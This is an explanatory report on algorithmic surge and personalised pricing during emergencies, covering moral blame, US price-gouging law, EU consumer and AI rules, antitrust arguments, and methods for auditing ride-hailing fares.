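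On both views, a shared fare of $48 would be better, and the cars would still carry 60 people. A company that can fill its cars at a lower shared fare therefore can't justify personal fares by saying they help rescue people.

### Whether people blame software less

Customers can be more forgiving when they think software set the price. In *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, Duani, Barasch and Morwitz (2024) found that people thought prices based on traits such as age and gender were fairer when an algorithm had set them than when a person had. The four studies each had between 276 and 469 participants, according to Columbia Business School. Barasch's explanation is that people feel less judged by an algorithm and see its price as "just math, not personal" (University of Colorado Boulder, *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*, 2024).

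This advantage did not extend to prices that vary with time and demand, such as surge fares, so saying "the algorithm did it" is unlikely to calm riders after an attack. Surge fares are not based on a rider's age or gender, so there may be no insult that using an algorithm would lessen.

Even when customers react better to prices set by software than to prices set by people, the difference can be small. Chen, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *The impact of differential pricing subject on consumer behavior*, asked 284 people in China to imagine paying $4,999 for a phone that another regular customer had bought for $4,799 on the same day. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to buy from the shop again averaged 2.87 if a pricing robot had set the prices and 2.43 if marketers had, so both groups were mostly unwilling to return.

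In a second experiment, 357 people imagined that a resale platform had valued their old phone at $1,400 and an identical one at $1,500. Some read that the platform had bought its pricing robot from another company, others that it had developed the robot itself and that the robot followed the platform's rules. When people believed the company controlled the pricing, they reacted worse to the robot than to human staff. Leniency towards the robot therefore seems to have come from the belief that nobody controlled the price. Sarial-Abi (2026) similarly reports in *Like Human, Like Algorithm* that members of legally protected groups react more negatively when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories as a human would.

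None of these experiments described an emergency, and they measured whom people blame, not who deserves it.

### Fault without intent

Suppose a company's software has learned to charge frightened riders $60, and no employee planned this or knew about it. The company might defend itself as follows:

1. To exploit people is to use their weakness on purpose.
2. Nobody at the company meant to use the riders' fear, and software has no purposes of its own.

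So nobody exploited the riders.

Philosophers disagree about the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how far an exploiter's attitudes and motives matter. But even if the premise is true, the defence fails as a general excuse, because exploitation is only one of the possible wrongs. Snyder and Brake object to riders being stranded because they can't afford $60, which happens whether or not anyone intends it.

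The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the landlord in the survey had told an agent to get as much as possible from every tenant and never asked how. The agent learns that one tenant has a new job and adds $40 to the rent. The landlord did not intend to exploit that particular tenant, but did ask for whatever would bring in the most money, and this was an obvious way to get it. Telling a pricing algorithm to maximise revenue is just as broad an instruction. A human agent could share the blame, but software can't, so either the people who gave the instruction are responsible or nobody is.

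Taylor calls pricing algorithms "neutral tools" and wants regulators to pursue those who use them maliciously. But if the tools are neutral, the people who use them should be responsible for the results, including users who meant no harm.

Negligence better describes the company's fault. It means failing to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm, and it requires no bad intention. The company can be negligent without having foreseen that its software would use bursts of searches or any other particular signal. The markup rule is in economics textbooks, and anyone who knows it can predict that software rewarded for revenue will charge more to people who are less able to refuse.

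Reasonable care also depends on how much a company must give up to take a precaution. In the two-fare example, charging $60 during search bursts raised revenue by only 1.6 per cent and left about 72 people without a ride they would have taken at $20. Forgoing that revenue to prevent that harm seems a modest thing to ask. The case is harder if a cap on fares would keep drivers at home, because the cap would then strand people too. A company unsure of this could still require a person to approve unusually high fares, or pay drivers extra itself for the first few hours.

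Several people may have been negligent, and dividing the fault among them doesn't reduce the total, even if each share is small. An engineer chose the reward, a manager approved it, and someone decided to launch without a limit. When a small hotel buys its pricing software, the owner may not know which inputs it uses, so more of the fault lies with the supplier, who does know and could have included a cap as standard. The owner is also partly at fault if the software had a setting for a maximum price and the owner left it blank.

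On a more lenient view, the duty begins only once a company knows about the pattern. This fits the history of ride-hailing quite well. Before Sandy, Uber could perhaps say that it had not thought about hurricanes. By the Brooklyn shooting in 2022, it had already limited or switched off surge pricing after a storm, a siege, a bombing and the London Bridge attack. It promised to refund "unintended charges", and probably nobody did intend them, but by then the company had good reason to expect them. Leaving software unchanged after it has caused a known harm is a decision, but Uber had made changes, including a round-the-clock security centre. The question about Brooklyn is therefore whether it had done enough.

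If a company's duty begins only when it knows that its algorithm charges people more in emergencies, every company is excused for its first disaster and has a reason not to check for others. A firm that never checks who pays its highest fares will never learn that they are people in trouble, so its duty will never begin. Requiring companies to make reasonable efforts to find out would address this, but a company that failed to look would then be negligent even though it did not know. Knowledge is therefore better understood as making the fault worse than as creating it.

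The early incidents in Sydney and London were public, so a ride-hailing company that starts up now cannot claim that it needs an attack of its own to learn from. A company that uses learned pricing can more honestly say it did not know that its system would charge people more for their distress, because no public case has shown such a system doing so. But the company, unlike its riders, could test before any emergency whether an urgency signal alone raises the price, so it has little excuse for not doing so.

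## What the law forbids and who is liable

American price-gouging laws compare the price during an emergency with an earlier one. A seller whose price is too far above the earlier one breaks the law unless higher costs explain the increase. Other reasons mostly don't matter, so a company can be liable whether its software was responding to a shortage, frightened buyers or a rival's price.

### The parts of a price-gouging law

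The United States has no federal price-gouging law, but 37 states and the District of Columbia have their own, as Justice Whitener explains in *Greenberg v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2024), a Washington Supreme Court decision. Each law has a trigger, usually an official declaration of emergency, and covers certain goods and services for a limited time. The baseline is the earlier price used for comparison, and the threshold is how far a seller may exceed it. Many laws also let sellers defend an increase by showing that their costs rose.

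Some states set the threshold as a percentage, generally between 10 and 25. Others ban "excessive" or "unconscionable" prices and leave the courts to decide what that means, and some ban any increase at all. The baseline can be the price immediately before the declaration or the price seven, ten or 30 days earlier.

The choice of baseline matters more when software sets the price. Suppose a shop has sold a torch for $20 all month, and its software raises the price to $26 when forecasters predict a hurricane. Two days later the governor declares an emergency. With a 10 per cent threshold, the shop can charge up to $28.60 if the baseline is the price just before the declaration, but only $22 if it is the price 30 days earlier.

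### A $200 home in California

Section 396 of California's Penal Code limits price increases for 30 days after the president, the governor or a local official declares an emergency. Sellers of housing, food, fuel, medical supplies and many other necessities cannot charge more than 10 per cent above their earlier prices. Officials can extend the limit. After the January 2025 fires, Los Angeles County kept renewing it until 28 May 2026, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney. That office recently secured a refund of $131,079.30 for one tenant.

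A home that cost $200 a night before the declaration can cost at most $220 after it. If Smart Pricing raised the price to $240, as in the earlier Airbnb example, the host would be offering the home for $20 more than the law allows. The California Attorney General's Office's *FAQs on Price Gouging* confirms that the limit covers nightly Airbnb listings, and that a landlord cannot accept a higher rent even if the tenant offers it. The limit also applies outside the disaster area. If a fire in San Diego County sends people to neighbouring Imperial County, hotels there cannot use the extra demand to raise their rates by more than 10 per cent.

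The limit can be lower if the host switches to monthly lets, because rent is then capped at 160 per cent of the federal estimate. If the estimate is $3,000, the host can charge up to $4,800 a month, or about $160 a night.

These rules work better for a home with a stable price than for a home that software reprices every day. If a home is empty when the emergency begins, its baseline is the most recent price the host offered. Suppose a fire starts on Monday, Smart Pricing raises the price from $200 to $240 overnight, and the declaration comes on Tuesday afternoon. The host can argue that the limit is now $264.

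It is also unclear how to treat a home that was already listed at $200 for Tuesday and $300 for Saturday. Hotels can defend a higher rate by showing that it was a regularly scheduled seasonal adjustment, but the housing rules have no such defence. This gap affects companies like Blueground, which attributed many of its higher advertised rents to the peak season.

For ordinary goods, a seller can pass on a supplier's price increase. Suppose a shop buys a torch for $10 and sells it for $15. The 10 per cent limit is $16.50, but if the supplier starts charging $14, the shop can charge $19. Someone who begins selling torches only after the declaration has no earlier price, so the limit is 50 per cent above cost. A new seller who paid $14 could therefore charge $21, $2 more than the established shop.

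### The 2026 amendment

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1365, which amends section 396. The bill grew out of a proposal that the Los Angeles City Attorney's office prepared after the fires, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

The main change extends the rent limit to leases of any length. Smith and Rubin (2025), in *Wildfire housing crisis tests California price-gouging law*, pointed out soon after the fires that the limit covered only leases of up to one year, so a landlord with a $4,000 apartment could ask $6,000 a month by insisting on a 13-month lease. Under the amended law, the limit for that apartment would be $4,400. The law also sets a nightly limit for homes that owners had not rented out by the night in the previous year, at one-thirtieth of the monthly limit based on federal rent estimates, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026).

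The amended section does not mention algorithms or listing platforms. A separate bill, SB 36, would have required housing platforms to remove illegal listings after being notified of them (LegiList, *SB 36*), but the governor vetoed it on 11 October 2025 (Cal OES, 2025). Lawmakers also dropped a plan to add war to the list of emergencies, the California Apartment Association reports. That plan would have limited wartime prices only for goods whose price increases the attorney general had linked to the war.

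### New York's "unconscionably excessive" prices

New York's law bans an "unconscionably excessive" price for essential goods and services during an "abnormal disruption of the market", but sets no fixed percentage. Under the text published by FindLaw, a judge can find a violation because the excess is extreme, because the seller used "unfair leverage", or both. The state can begin its case by showing a gross disparity between the price charged and either the seller's own earlier price or the price of similar goods nearby. The seller can answer that the increase only preserved its profit margin, or that its costs rose for reasons it could not control.

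The profit-margin defence could help a ride-hailing company that passes the surge increase on to its drivers. If a $20 fare rises to $30 and the driver receives the whole extra $10, the company makes no more on the ride, but it loses this defence if it keeps the $10. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation or three times the seller's receipts for the goods or services, whichever is greater.

A disruption that is only "imminently threatened" can count, so the law may apply before a storm arrives. The law's list of causes ends with a reference to the governor declaring a state of emergency, and it is unclear whether that condition applies to every cause on the list. R Street Institute's *New York's Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* (2025), an essay by a critic of these laws, describes New York's as enforceable without a declaration. Uber's 2014 agreement with the state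 reportedly required one.

In January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, finalised six rules that make the standard more precise. *Understanding New York's New Price-Gouging Rules* (Ryan, 2026) explains that an increase of more than 10 per cent now creates a presumption of gross disparity. For a seller with more than 30 per cent of the market, any increase creates a presumption that it broke the law. If the usual fare is $20, a small company would face a presumption above $22, and a dominant one even at $20.50. Either could rebut the presumption with evidence about costs or profits.

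The rules also describe unfair leverage, and one of their examples, exploiting customers' lack of alternatives, is unusually close to the urgency effect. Investigators could use it against a company whose fares rose because the subway had closed and riders could not refuse. The company's own estimates of price elasticity might be good evidence.

James had also proposed a rule for automated prices. In the 2023 version, the baseline was the median price for the same item at the same time one week before the disruption, according to the National Law Review. Suppose five riders paid $18, $20, $20, $26 and $40 for the same trip at 6 p.m. on the Friday before a blizzard. The median is $20, so one very high fare would not raise the baseline. Newsday reported the example of a ride that costs 15 per cent more during a blizzard, which here would be $23. Under Uber's 2014 agreement, a few days of heavy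 surge pricing could raise the limit for the same ride to $62.

R Street's essay argued that a similar benchmark in the February 2025 proposals penalises sellers for responding to changing conditions. Ryan's summary of the final rules lists neither a separate benchmark nor an exemption for automated prices, so a company should assume that the 10 per cent presumption also applies to prices set by software.

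The same essay gives an example of how the cost defence can fail. During an ice storm in January 1998, a hardware shop in Chazy, near the Canadian border, brought in 54 generators from Vermont. It sold those ordered in advance at its ordinary markup and added all the extra costs of the trip to the price of the last 14. The state fined the shop, arguing that it should have spread the costs across all the weekend's sales. If the trip had cost an extra $1,080, spreading it over all 54 generators would have added $20 to each, while charging it to only 14 would have added about $77.

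A pricing algorithm could make the same mistake many times a day if it charged the cost of an emergency delivery only to the customers who happened to buy last. To use the cost defence, a company needs records that connect each higher price to a higher cost. An algorithm that sets prices only by demand doesn't produce such records.

### Amazon in Washington state

Washington has no price-gouging statute, but five customers are suing Amazon there under the state's general ban on unfair business practices. One, a 74-year-old Californian with asthma, paid $58.19 for three bottles of bleach in April 2020, 168 per cent more than the January price. Another paid $39.97 for a two-pound pouch of yeast, up 469 per cent from about $7. Both told the court they could not find the product elsewhere.

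Amazon argued that price gouging is not an unfair practice under Washington law. In August 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the kind of gouging the customers allege can be unfair. It refused to treat every increase of 15 per cent or more during an emergency as unfair, so each case will depend more on its facts. Justice Whitener called the ruling narrow because the court had to assume at that stage that the customers' allegations were true.

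On 5 January 2026, a federal judge let the case continue, rejecting Amazon's argument that the state court had interpreted the law too broadly, as Riley reports in *Amazon Can't Beat Pandemic-Era Price-Gouging Suit In Wash* (2026). The judge did not find that Amazon had overcharged anyone. Together, the two rulings suggest that a seller may face a gouging claim even in a state whose legislature has never passed a gouging law.

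### Whether the seller has to mean it

Neither California nor New York requires proof that a seller meant to exploit anyone. California bans selling or offering something above the limit, and its defences concern costs, contracts and, for hotels, the season. In New York, a price can be illegal because of the size of the excess alone. A company is therefore in much the same legal position whether its software learned to raise prices or a person raised them.

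Companies argue that some of these increases were accidents. Phair and Marcus, in *Price Gouging and Dynamic Pricing*, a summary for a retail trade body, write that retailers' growing use of pricing software during the pandemic sometimes caused "unintended or unforeseen price spikes". This argument might persuade a court to impose a smaller penalty, but neither law lists it as a defence.

A criminal case is harder to prove because another part of California's Penal Code requires intent or criminal negligence for a crime. Violating section 396 can lead to a year in jail and a $10,000 fine. The California Apartment Association reports that landlords and other businesses opposed SB 1365 partly because they feared "inadvertent violations under a criminal statute". Prosecutors can also drop cases. A Los Angeles case against an animal-boarding business ended in dismissal after the authorities confirmed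 that no customer had paid an illegal fee, although the law also bans offering a service at an illegal price.

Civil cases are better suited than criminal ones to prices that nobody chose deliberately, because a city can seek refunds, penalties and a court order without having to show that an employee had a guilty mind.

### Who counts as the seller

A shop owner who sets a price by hand is obviously the seller, but pricing software can divide that decision among a host, a platform and a software supplier. The law's wording determines which of them is liable.

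A host who uses Smart Pricing is still offering the home, so it is no defence that Airbnb's tool chose $240. Airbnb may be liable as well. California's housing rule covers anyone who increases the rent "advertised, offered, or charged", and in June 2026 a judge let Los Angeles's lawsuit proceed partly because Airbnb advertised the homes and charged for the stays. Uber would find it harder to blame someone else because its software, not its drivers, sets the fare.

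A company that only supplies pricing software is harder to hold liable. New York's law applies to everyone in the "chain of distribution" of the goods, which includes manufacturers and wholesalers, but a firm that sends a recommended price to a hotel does not distribute hotel rooms. If the hotel follows the recommendation and breaks the law, the hotel is the obvious defendant. It might then try to recover what it has to pay from the software supplier under their contract.

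The price that shoppers see on an online marketplace can rise without making any seller liable. When Amazon runs out of cheap masks, the product page shows an independent shop's higher price instead. California law compares each seller's price with what "that person" charged before. The independent shop has not raised its price, and Amazon is no longer selling masks.

### What falls outside these laws

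Price limits that begin when an emergency is declared often don't cover its first hours. In Los Angeles the declaration came on the day the fires broke out, but an attack may be over before any official has signed one. After the London Bridge attack, fares surged for only 43 minutes. Worse, the limit can be calculated from a price that has already surged. If a $20 fare has risen to $42 when the declaration comes, a limit of 10 per cent above the price immediately before the declaration would be $46.20.

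California officials can avoid this problem for most goods and services by setting an earlier baseline date in the declaration. If the governor chose the day before the attack, the limit would return to $22. An automated price could become illegal as soon as the governor signed, so a company would need software that can apply the new limit immediately.

That example assumes section 396 covers the ride, which is uncertain. The law includes "transportation" but defines it as a service that moves or stores personal or business *property*. Section 396 may therefore limit the price of moving a family's furniture out of a fire zone but not the family's taxi fare. But the legislature told courts to interpret the section broadly, and the attorney general's guide lists transportation without this restriction. New York's law is clearer because it covers services vital to people's health, safety and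 welfare.

The Airline Deregulation Act, a 1978 federal law, prevents states from regulating airlines' prices. Unless the federal government acts, American passengers in an evacuation depend on voluntary caps like those before Hurricane Irma.

Gouging laws do not cover private emergencies, because governors do not declare emergencies for individual families. Someone whose mother is dying may need a seat on the next flight as badly as an evacuee does, and a parent may need a taxi to the hospital just as badly at 3 a.m. on an ordinary night. Protecting these buyers would require a law that applies all year.

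### Rules on personalised prices

New York's algorithmic pricing disclosure law took effect on 10 November 2025. A business that uses personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Each violation can cost $1,000, Talk of the Sound's *New York Attorney General Releases Top 10 Consumer Complaints of 2025* (2026) reports. Federal judge Jed Rakoff rejected a constitutional challenge to the law, finding the required statement "factual and uncontroversial", according to Kelley Drye's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*.

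The law requires only a notice, so the company can still charge the price. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* exempts ride-hailing companies from the notice if they use a passenger's location "solely to calculate the fare based on mileage and trip duration." A company that used the location to guess how badly the passenger needed to leave could not rely on that exception.

In June 2026 New York's legislature went further and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban most prices based on personal data. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). In *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026), the privacy group EPIC counts the legislature as the third to pass such a ban, after Maryland's and Connecticut's. New Jersey has since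 passed a law on data-driven pricing too, Geoghegan and colleagues report, and legislators across the country introduced more than 40 bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing in 2026.

If Hochul signs the act, the attorney general will be able to enforce it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Passes One Fair Price Act Banning Surveillance Pricing* (2026). Legislators removed a provision that would have let customers sue. The American Economic Liberties Project wants the governor to restore it (*NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction*, 2026). Without that provision, a rider who was overcharged on an ordinary night would have to persuade the state to take the case.

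The act would cover a fare that rose because a rider's phone battery was low, since that information relates to a particular device. It would not cover a fare that rose for everyone near a fire, because the company needs only the number of requests in the area. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) adds that the act's definition of personal data excludes some location data that people knowingly provide. That exclusion could well apply to a pickup address that a rider types into an app.

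The table compares these laws in four situations, assuming that the One Fair Price Act takes effect.

| Situation | California's gouging law | New York's gouging law | One Fair Price Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nightly rental costs 20% more for everyone after an official declares a wildfire emergency | Banned | Probably banned, unless costs rose | Allowed |
| A taxi fare doubles for everyone near a shooting, with no declaration | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
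| One rider pays more on a normal night because of a low phone battery | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A last-minute flight to see a dying parent is expensive for everyone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

No law in the table covers every situation, and none applies to the expensive flight. Gouging laws cover prices shown to everyone in a disaster zone, while the new personalised-pricing laws can protect individuals when there is no public emergency. A company barred from using personal data could rely more on signals such as neighbourhood and time of day, which can also reveal urgent need.

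Federal regulators have so far studied personalised prices more than they have restricted them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, began a study in 2024 and asked seven suppliers of pricing tools for their client lists. Geoghegan and colleagues report that the lists included 250 companies. In January 2025, the agency's staff published early findings that described tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a shopper identified as a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers first.

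A parent searching for a thermometer at midnight probably has a sick child, so the example is close to a private emergency. But it only illustrates what such tools could do and isn't evidence that any company has done it. The findings created no new rule, and they concerned individual data, so they have little bearing on prices that rise for a whole city.

### European rules on exploiting misfortune

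European Union law comes closer to the moral charge of exploitation. Article 8 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive selling, which it defines as harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 9 lists factors for courts to consider, including whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

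Unlike American gouging laws, Article 9 does not require a declared emergency, so it could cover a parent's dying as well as a terrorist attack. But it applies only if the trader knows about the customer's misfortune. Uber said it suspended surge pricing as soon as it heard about the London Bridge attack, which happened while Britain was still in the EU. If so, Uber did not know about the riders' misfortune while its software was raising their fares. During the Sydney siege, a tweet from Uber showed that it knew, so the case against it would have been much stronger under a rule like Article 9.

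Knowledge is even harder to prove when the software has learned how to set prices, because employees may never have looked at the patterns it found. A court might be less forgiving after the first complaint, because managers would then know what the software was doing.

The case must also involve undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. An app that plainly shows a $60 fare gives the rider accurate information. The rider might also have been more willing to ride at $20, so the higher price did not cause the purchase. A lawyer could reply that the directive also covers decisions about the *terms* of a purchase, and that fear led the rider to accept terms a calm person would have refused. The case would be stronger if the app had added pressure, such as a countdown to a fare increase.

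Another EU rule requires online sellers to tell buyers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. It does not apply to prices that respond only to market demand, so a surge fare shown to everyone needs no notice. The rule is part of the Consumer Rights Directive, which largely excludes passenger transport, including taxis. It could therefore cover a personalised price for a generator but not a personalised taxi fare out of a flooded town.

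Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This applies when a system has the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so the ban does not depend on the company's intentions. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

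The ban is a poor fit for most emergency pricing. A fixed formula that divides requests by drivers is probably not an AI system under the act, although a learned pricing policy could be. Being near a bomb is not obviously a social or economic situation, and riders of every income would see the same fare. The strongest case for applying the ban would involve software that had learned to charge more in poor districts where few people own cars. If residents stayed behind in a flood because of the fare, the harm could be significant. A regulator would still have to show that the software distorted their behaviour rather than just making the ride unaffordable.

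### An antitrust case against surge pricing

The legal scholar Ramsi Woodcock would restrict surge pricing at all times, not only in emergencies. *The Efficient Queue and the Case Against Dynamic Pricing* (2020) argues that antitrust law, which protects competition, should stop companies from using software to raise prices when demand suddenly jumps. Woodcock's argument is roughly that the company was already willing to sell at the ordinary price and supply cannot grow much in a few minutes, so the higher price mostly moves money from buyers to the seller. A queue could ration the goods instead. Courts generally treat consumer welfare as the purpose of antitrust law.

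In the earlier example with 300 frightened riders and 60 cars, the company earns an extra $4,560 by raising the fare from $20 to $96, but carries no additional riders. The economic reply is that higher fares sometimes bring more cars, and that a queue does not give the available cars to the people who value them most. Woodcock's argument is therefore strongest for a short, sudden emergency in which few extra drivers can arrive.

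The legal objection is more serious, because American antitrust law does not ban high prices as such. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court said that a monopolist may lawfully charge monopoly prices. A violation normally requires an agreement that restrains competition or conduct that shuts out rivals, and one company's surge formula is usually neither. Woodcock's proposal would therefore require courts to change their approach or legislators to pass a new law.

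Spencer Meyer, an Uber rider, tried to get around this obstacle by arguing that the agreement was among the drivers. He claimed that if drivers are independent businesses, an app that sets the same fares for all of them is fixing prices. Judge Rakoff let the case go forward in 2016, but it then went to private arbitration, and the arbitrator ruled for Uber in 2020.

Woodcock's argument is stronger under EU competition law, which expressly prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair selling prices. A regulator would still have to prove that the company was dominant and that its emergency fares were unfair, not merely high. A ride-hailing company with several rivals might not be dominant, even if only its app had a car nearby on the night of an attack.

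## How auditors detect pricing that responds to distress

To show that software charges people more because they are desperate, an auditor has to see how the price changes when only their desperation changes. Auditors can prove more when they have more access to the company's data and software. Customers and researchers usually see only prices and a few cars on a map. Drivers and regulators can sometimes obtain a company's records, and the company can run its own software on any situation it likes.

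### Scripted accounts

A researcher with no access to a company can write a program that imitates a customer. For their 2015 audit of Uber, Chen and colleagues opened 43 accounts and wrote a script that contacted Uber every five seconds from a chosen location, as the phone app did. Each reply listed the eight nearest cars, the expected wait and the surge multiplier.

The researchers measured supply by counting the different cars that appeared in each five-minute period. To estimate demand, they counted cars that vanished from the map without driving out of the area, because a car disappears when its driver accepts a ride. When they tested this method by replaying New York's taxi records through a simulated app, it detected 97 per cent of the taxis and 95 per cent of the disappearances.

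Uber's multiplier rose as spare supply shrank, which is good evidence that the software responded to crowding. But a model based on spare supply, waiting times and the current multiplier explained only 37 to 57 per cent of the variation in the next multiplier. Urgency could explain some of the rest, as could random noise and any data that Uber does not disclose.

This way of measuring demand would be unreliable in an emergency because it counts only people who get a car. If 60 cars are free and all of them leave with passengers, measured demand is 60 whether 80 people wanted a ride or 300. The auditor could then mistake a price increase caused by a large crowd for one caused by urgency. The script also counts a driver who logs off out of fear as a pickup, so if 40 drivers take passengers and 20 go home, it again records 60 rides.

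The script must also be running in the right place before the emergency starts. In midtown Manhattan, each scripted phone could detect cars only within about 250 metres, so covering a whole city would take a very large number of accounts. Lyft was harder to monitor because it showed its surge price only after a rider had requested a car, and the researchers did not want to call drivers for rides they would not take. Uber's terms of service prevented Chen and colleagues from publishing their data, which makes the audit harder for others to check.

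Collecting prices without any measure of supply is easier but proves less. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* searched price records from many places for surges like those at Washington's Reagan airport, where it reports suspected artificial shortages of cars. The statistics did not clearly separate places with suspected artificial surges from the others. Price records may be no better at showing whether riders were frightened.

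### Paired tests

In a paired test, two or more buyers request the same thing at the same time, and the auditor compares their prices. If the buyers differ in only one respect, such as their phones' battery levels, a consistent price gap suggests that the software responds to that difference.

A single price difference between customers is weak evidence of personalised pricing. In April 2015 Chen and colleagues noticed that phones in the same area sometimes received different surge multipliers at the same moment. Uber's engineers traced these differences, which had looked like personalised pricing, to a bug that sent random customers the multiplier from the previous five minutes. Each error lasted 20 to 30 seconds, and about nine in ten affected only one of the study's 43 phones. Two people standing a few metres apart could also see very different fares if the boundary between two surge areas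 ran between them.

An auditor should start with identical phones, to measure how much prices vary for unrelated reasons. To test whether a low battery raises the price, the auditor could then put two phones side by side, choose at random which one has a nearly flat battery, and repeat this many times with different accounts. Suppose the price gap within a pair typically varies by about $2 for unrelated reasons. Over 100 pairs, the average gap has a standard error of $2 / √100, or 20 cents. The test would easily detect a $1 surcharge for a low battery, but probably not a surcharge of 10 cents.

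The same method could test some location-based signals of urgency. One volunteer could request a car from a hospital entrance and another from an office across the street, for trips of the same length. Even if the hospital fare were higher over hundreds of pairs at many hospitals, the auditor would need to rule out ordinary causes, such as a slow road into the hospital grounds.

Even a well-designed paired test misses any increase that both buyers pay. If everyone near an attack sees a fare of $60 instead of $20, two phones there will show the same fare.

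### The Consumer Reports test of Uber and Lyft

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports recruited 174 volunteers to compare fares on Uber and Lyft. In three online tests, they checked prices on 30 routes in 17 American states, half of them on each app, and sent in screenshots. Volunteers generally checked each route within six minutes of one another, often within the same minute. In 12 more tests in Portland, Oregon, volunteers bought rides.

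All 30 online routes had at least two groups of prices that were 5 per cent or more apart. The median difference between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4 per cent. The 55 people who priced an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City saw 29 different prices. About half would have paid roughly $40, but seven saw fares below $31 and six saw fares of around $50, $55 or $65.

Discounts caused much of the spread in fares. In Phoenix, 18 people recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m., and the fares before discounts were roughly $55, $57, $58 and $60. After discounts they ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a difference of 38 per cent. Both companies say they use personal data to choose who gets promotions, but not to set base fares. Consumer Reports does not dispute this, but it questions whether market forces alone explain the differences it found.

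It also judged 12.4 per cent of the advertised discounts to be fake. On one Florida route, the app showed a volunteer a fare cut from $82.08 to $65.95, while 40 others saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. An auditor who recorded the crossed-out price as the normal fare would therefore have the wrong baseline.

Uber replied in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that these were different trips in a changing market. Its prices can change within seconds, while a screenshot shows the time only to the minute. The app also holds each rider's fare for a while, so two screenshots from the same minute can show prices set at different moments. Phones lying side by side can report slightly different locations, and many volunteers requesting the same trip at once could look like a jump in demand. Uber added that over 80 per cent of the original fares in the data it received were within 5 per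 cent of the median. On discounts, it argued that a route's median fare is not the true price of any particular trip, and that a crossed-out price beside the words "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past fares.

Uber's figure and the 42.4 per cent can both be correct, because Uber counted fares before discounts, while the 42.4 per cent compares the highest and lowest prices people would have paid. In Phoenix, all four base fares were within 5 per cent of $57.50, but the final prices were much further apart.

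The objection about timing is plausible. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers priced a Lyft ride at 8:26 p.m. and saw base fares of about $12.93 or $14.99. The software may have sorted customers into two groups, or the price may have changed once during that minute. It would help to check whether the same volunteers repeatedly saw the higher fare on other routes.

The claim that the test itself raised prices is weaker. A few dozen people are a small part of demand in a large city, and the 43 scripted phones did not cause a surge when the researchers tested them together in quiet areas in the winter of 2013–14. But those phones only opened the app, while the volunteers entered a destination and asked for a price. Uber's software has also changed since then.

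The study's main weakness is that it did not randomly assign anything that might affect the price. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), Derek Kravitz, who led the study, says that some volunteers had location services on and others did not, and that some belonged to Uber's paid membership scheme. Consumer Reports also had no data on the supply of drivers, and it says its volunteers did not represent the American population.

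Mistakes in the data matter more when auditors compare extreme prices. Consumer Reports first announced a median difference of about 50 per cent. Uber then found that one volunteer had priced rides booked in advance, which usually cost more, and that two had entered the wrong address. Removing these volunteers' prices lowered the median difference from 49.8 to 42.4 per cent.

CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms* describes a smaller test in which eight people sat in one room in Los Angeles and checked the prices of five rides at the same time. Their fares often differed by only a few cents. That fits Uber's explanation, since the phones were closer together and people checked prices closer to the same moment. But the gap between the highest and lowest price also tends to be smaller among eight people than among 55, so the two tests don't necessarily conflict.

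The Consumer Reports study shows that people who request the same route within minutes of each other can see very different prices, and that discounts are an important reason. It can't show which facts about a rider, if any, changed the base fare. It also did not test emergencies or compare riders in urgent need with riders who could wait.

### Event studies

Event studies, which compare price changes in affected and unaffected places, can detect an increase that everyone pays. The estimated effect is

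(affected area, during − before) − (comparison area, during − before)

Suppose fares near an attack rise from $20 to $60, while fares for a similar trip across the city rise from $20 to $22. The attack's estimated effect is ($60 − $20) − ($22 − $20), or $38. Subtracting the increase across the city removes the $2 that fares near the attack would probably have risen anyway.

This calculation assumes that the attack did not affect fares in the comparison area, which may be wrong because drivers and riders can move. If drivers left that area to work near the attack, and their leaving caused $1.50 of the $2 fare increase there, the true effect is $39.50. A comparison area further away reduces this problem but may be less similar. Staff can also distort the result by capping fares halfway through the event, so a two-hour average might not show 40 minutes of very high prices.

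The auditor should use quoted prices rather than receipts, because receipts leave out everyone who saw the fare and didn't book. Receipts also mix different trips, so if people fleeing an attack travel twice as far as usual, the average receipt will rise even if the price per mile does not.

To see how unusual the result is, the auditor can make the same calculation for each of the previous 99 evenings, when there was no attack. If the largest difference on any of them was $9, chance is an unlikely explanation for $38. If $38 gaps turn up every other weekend, the attack may have had little to do with the gap that night.

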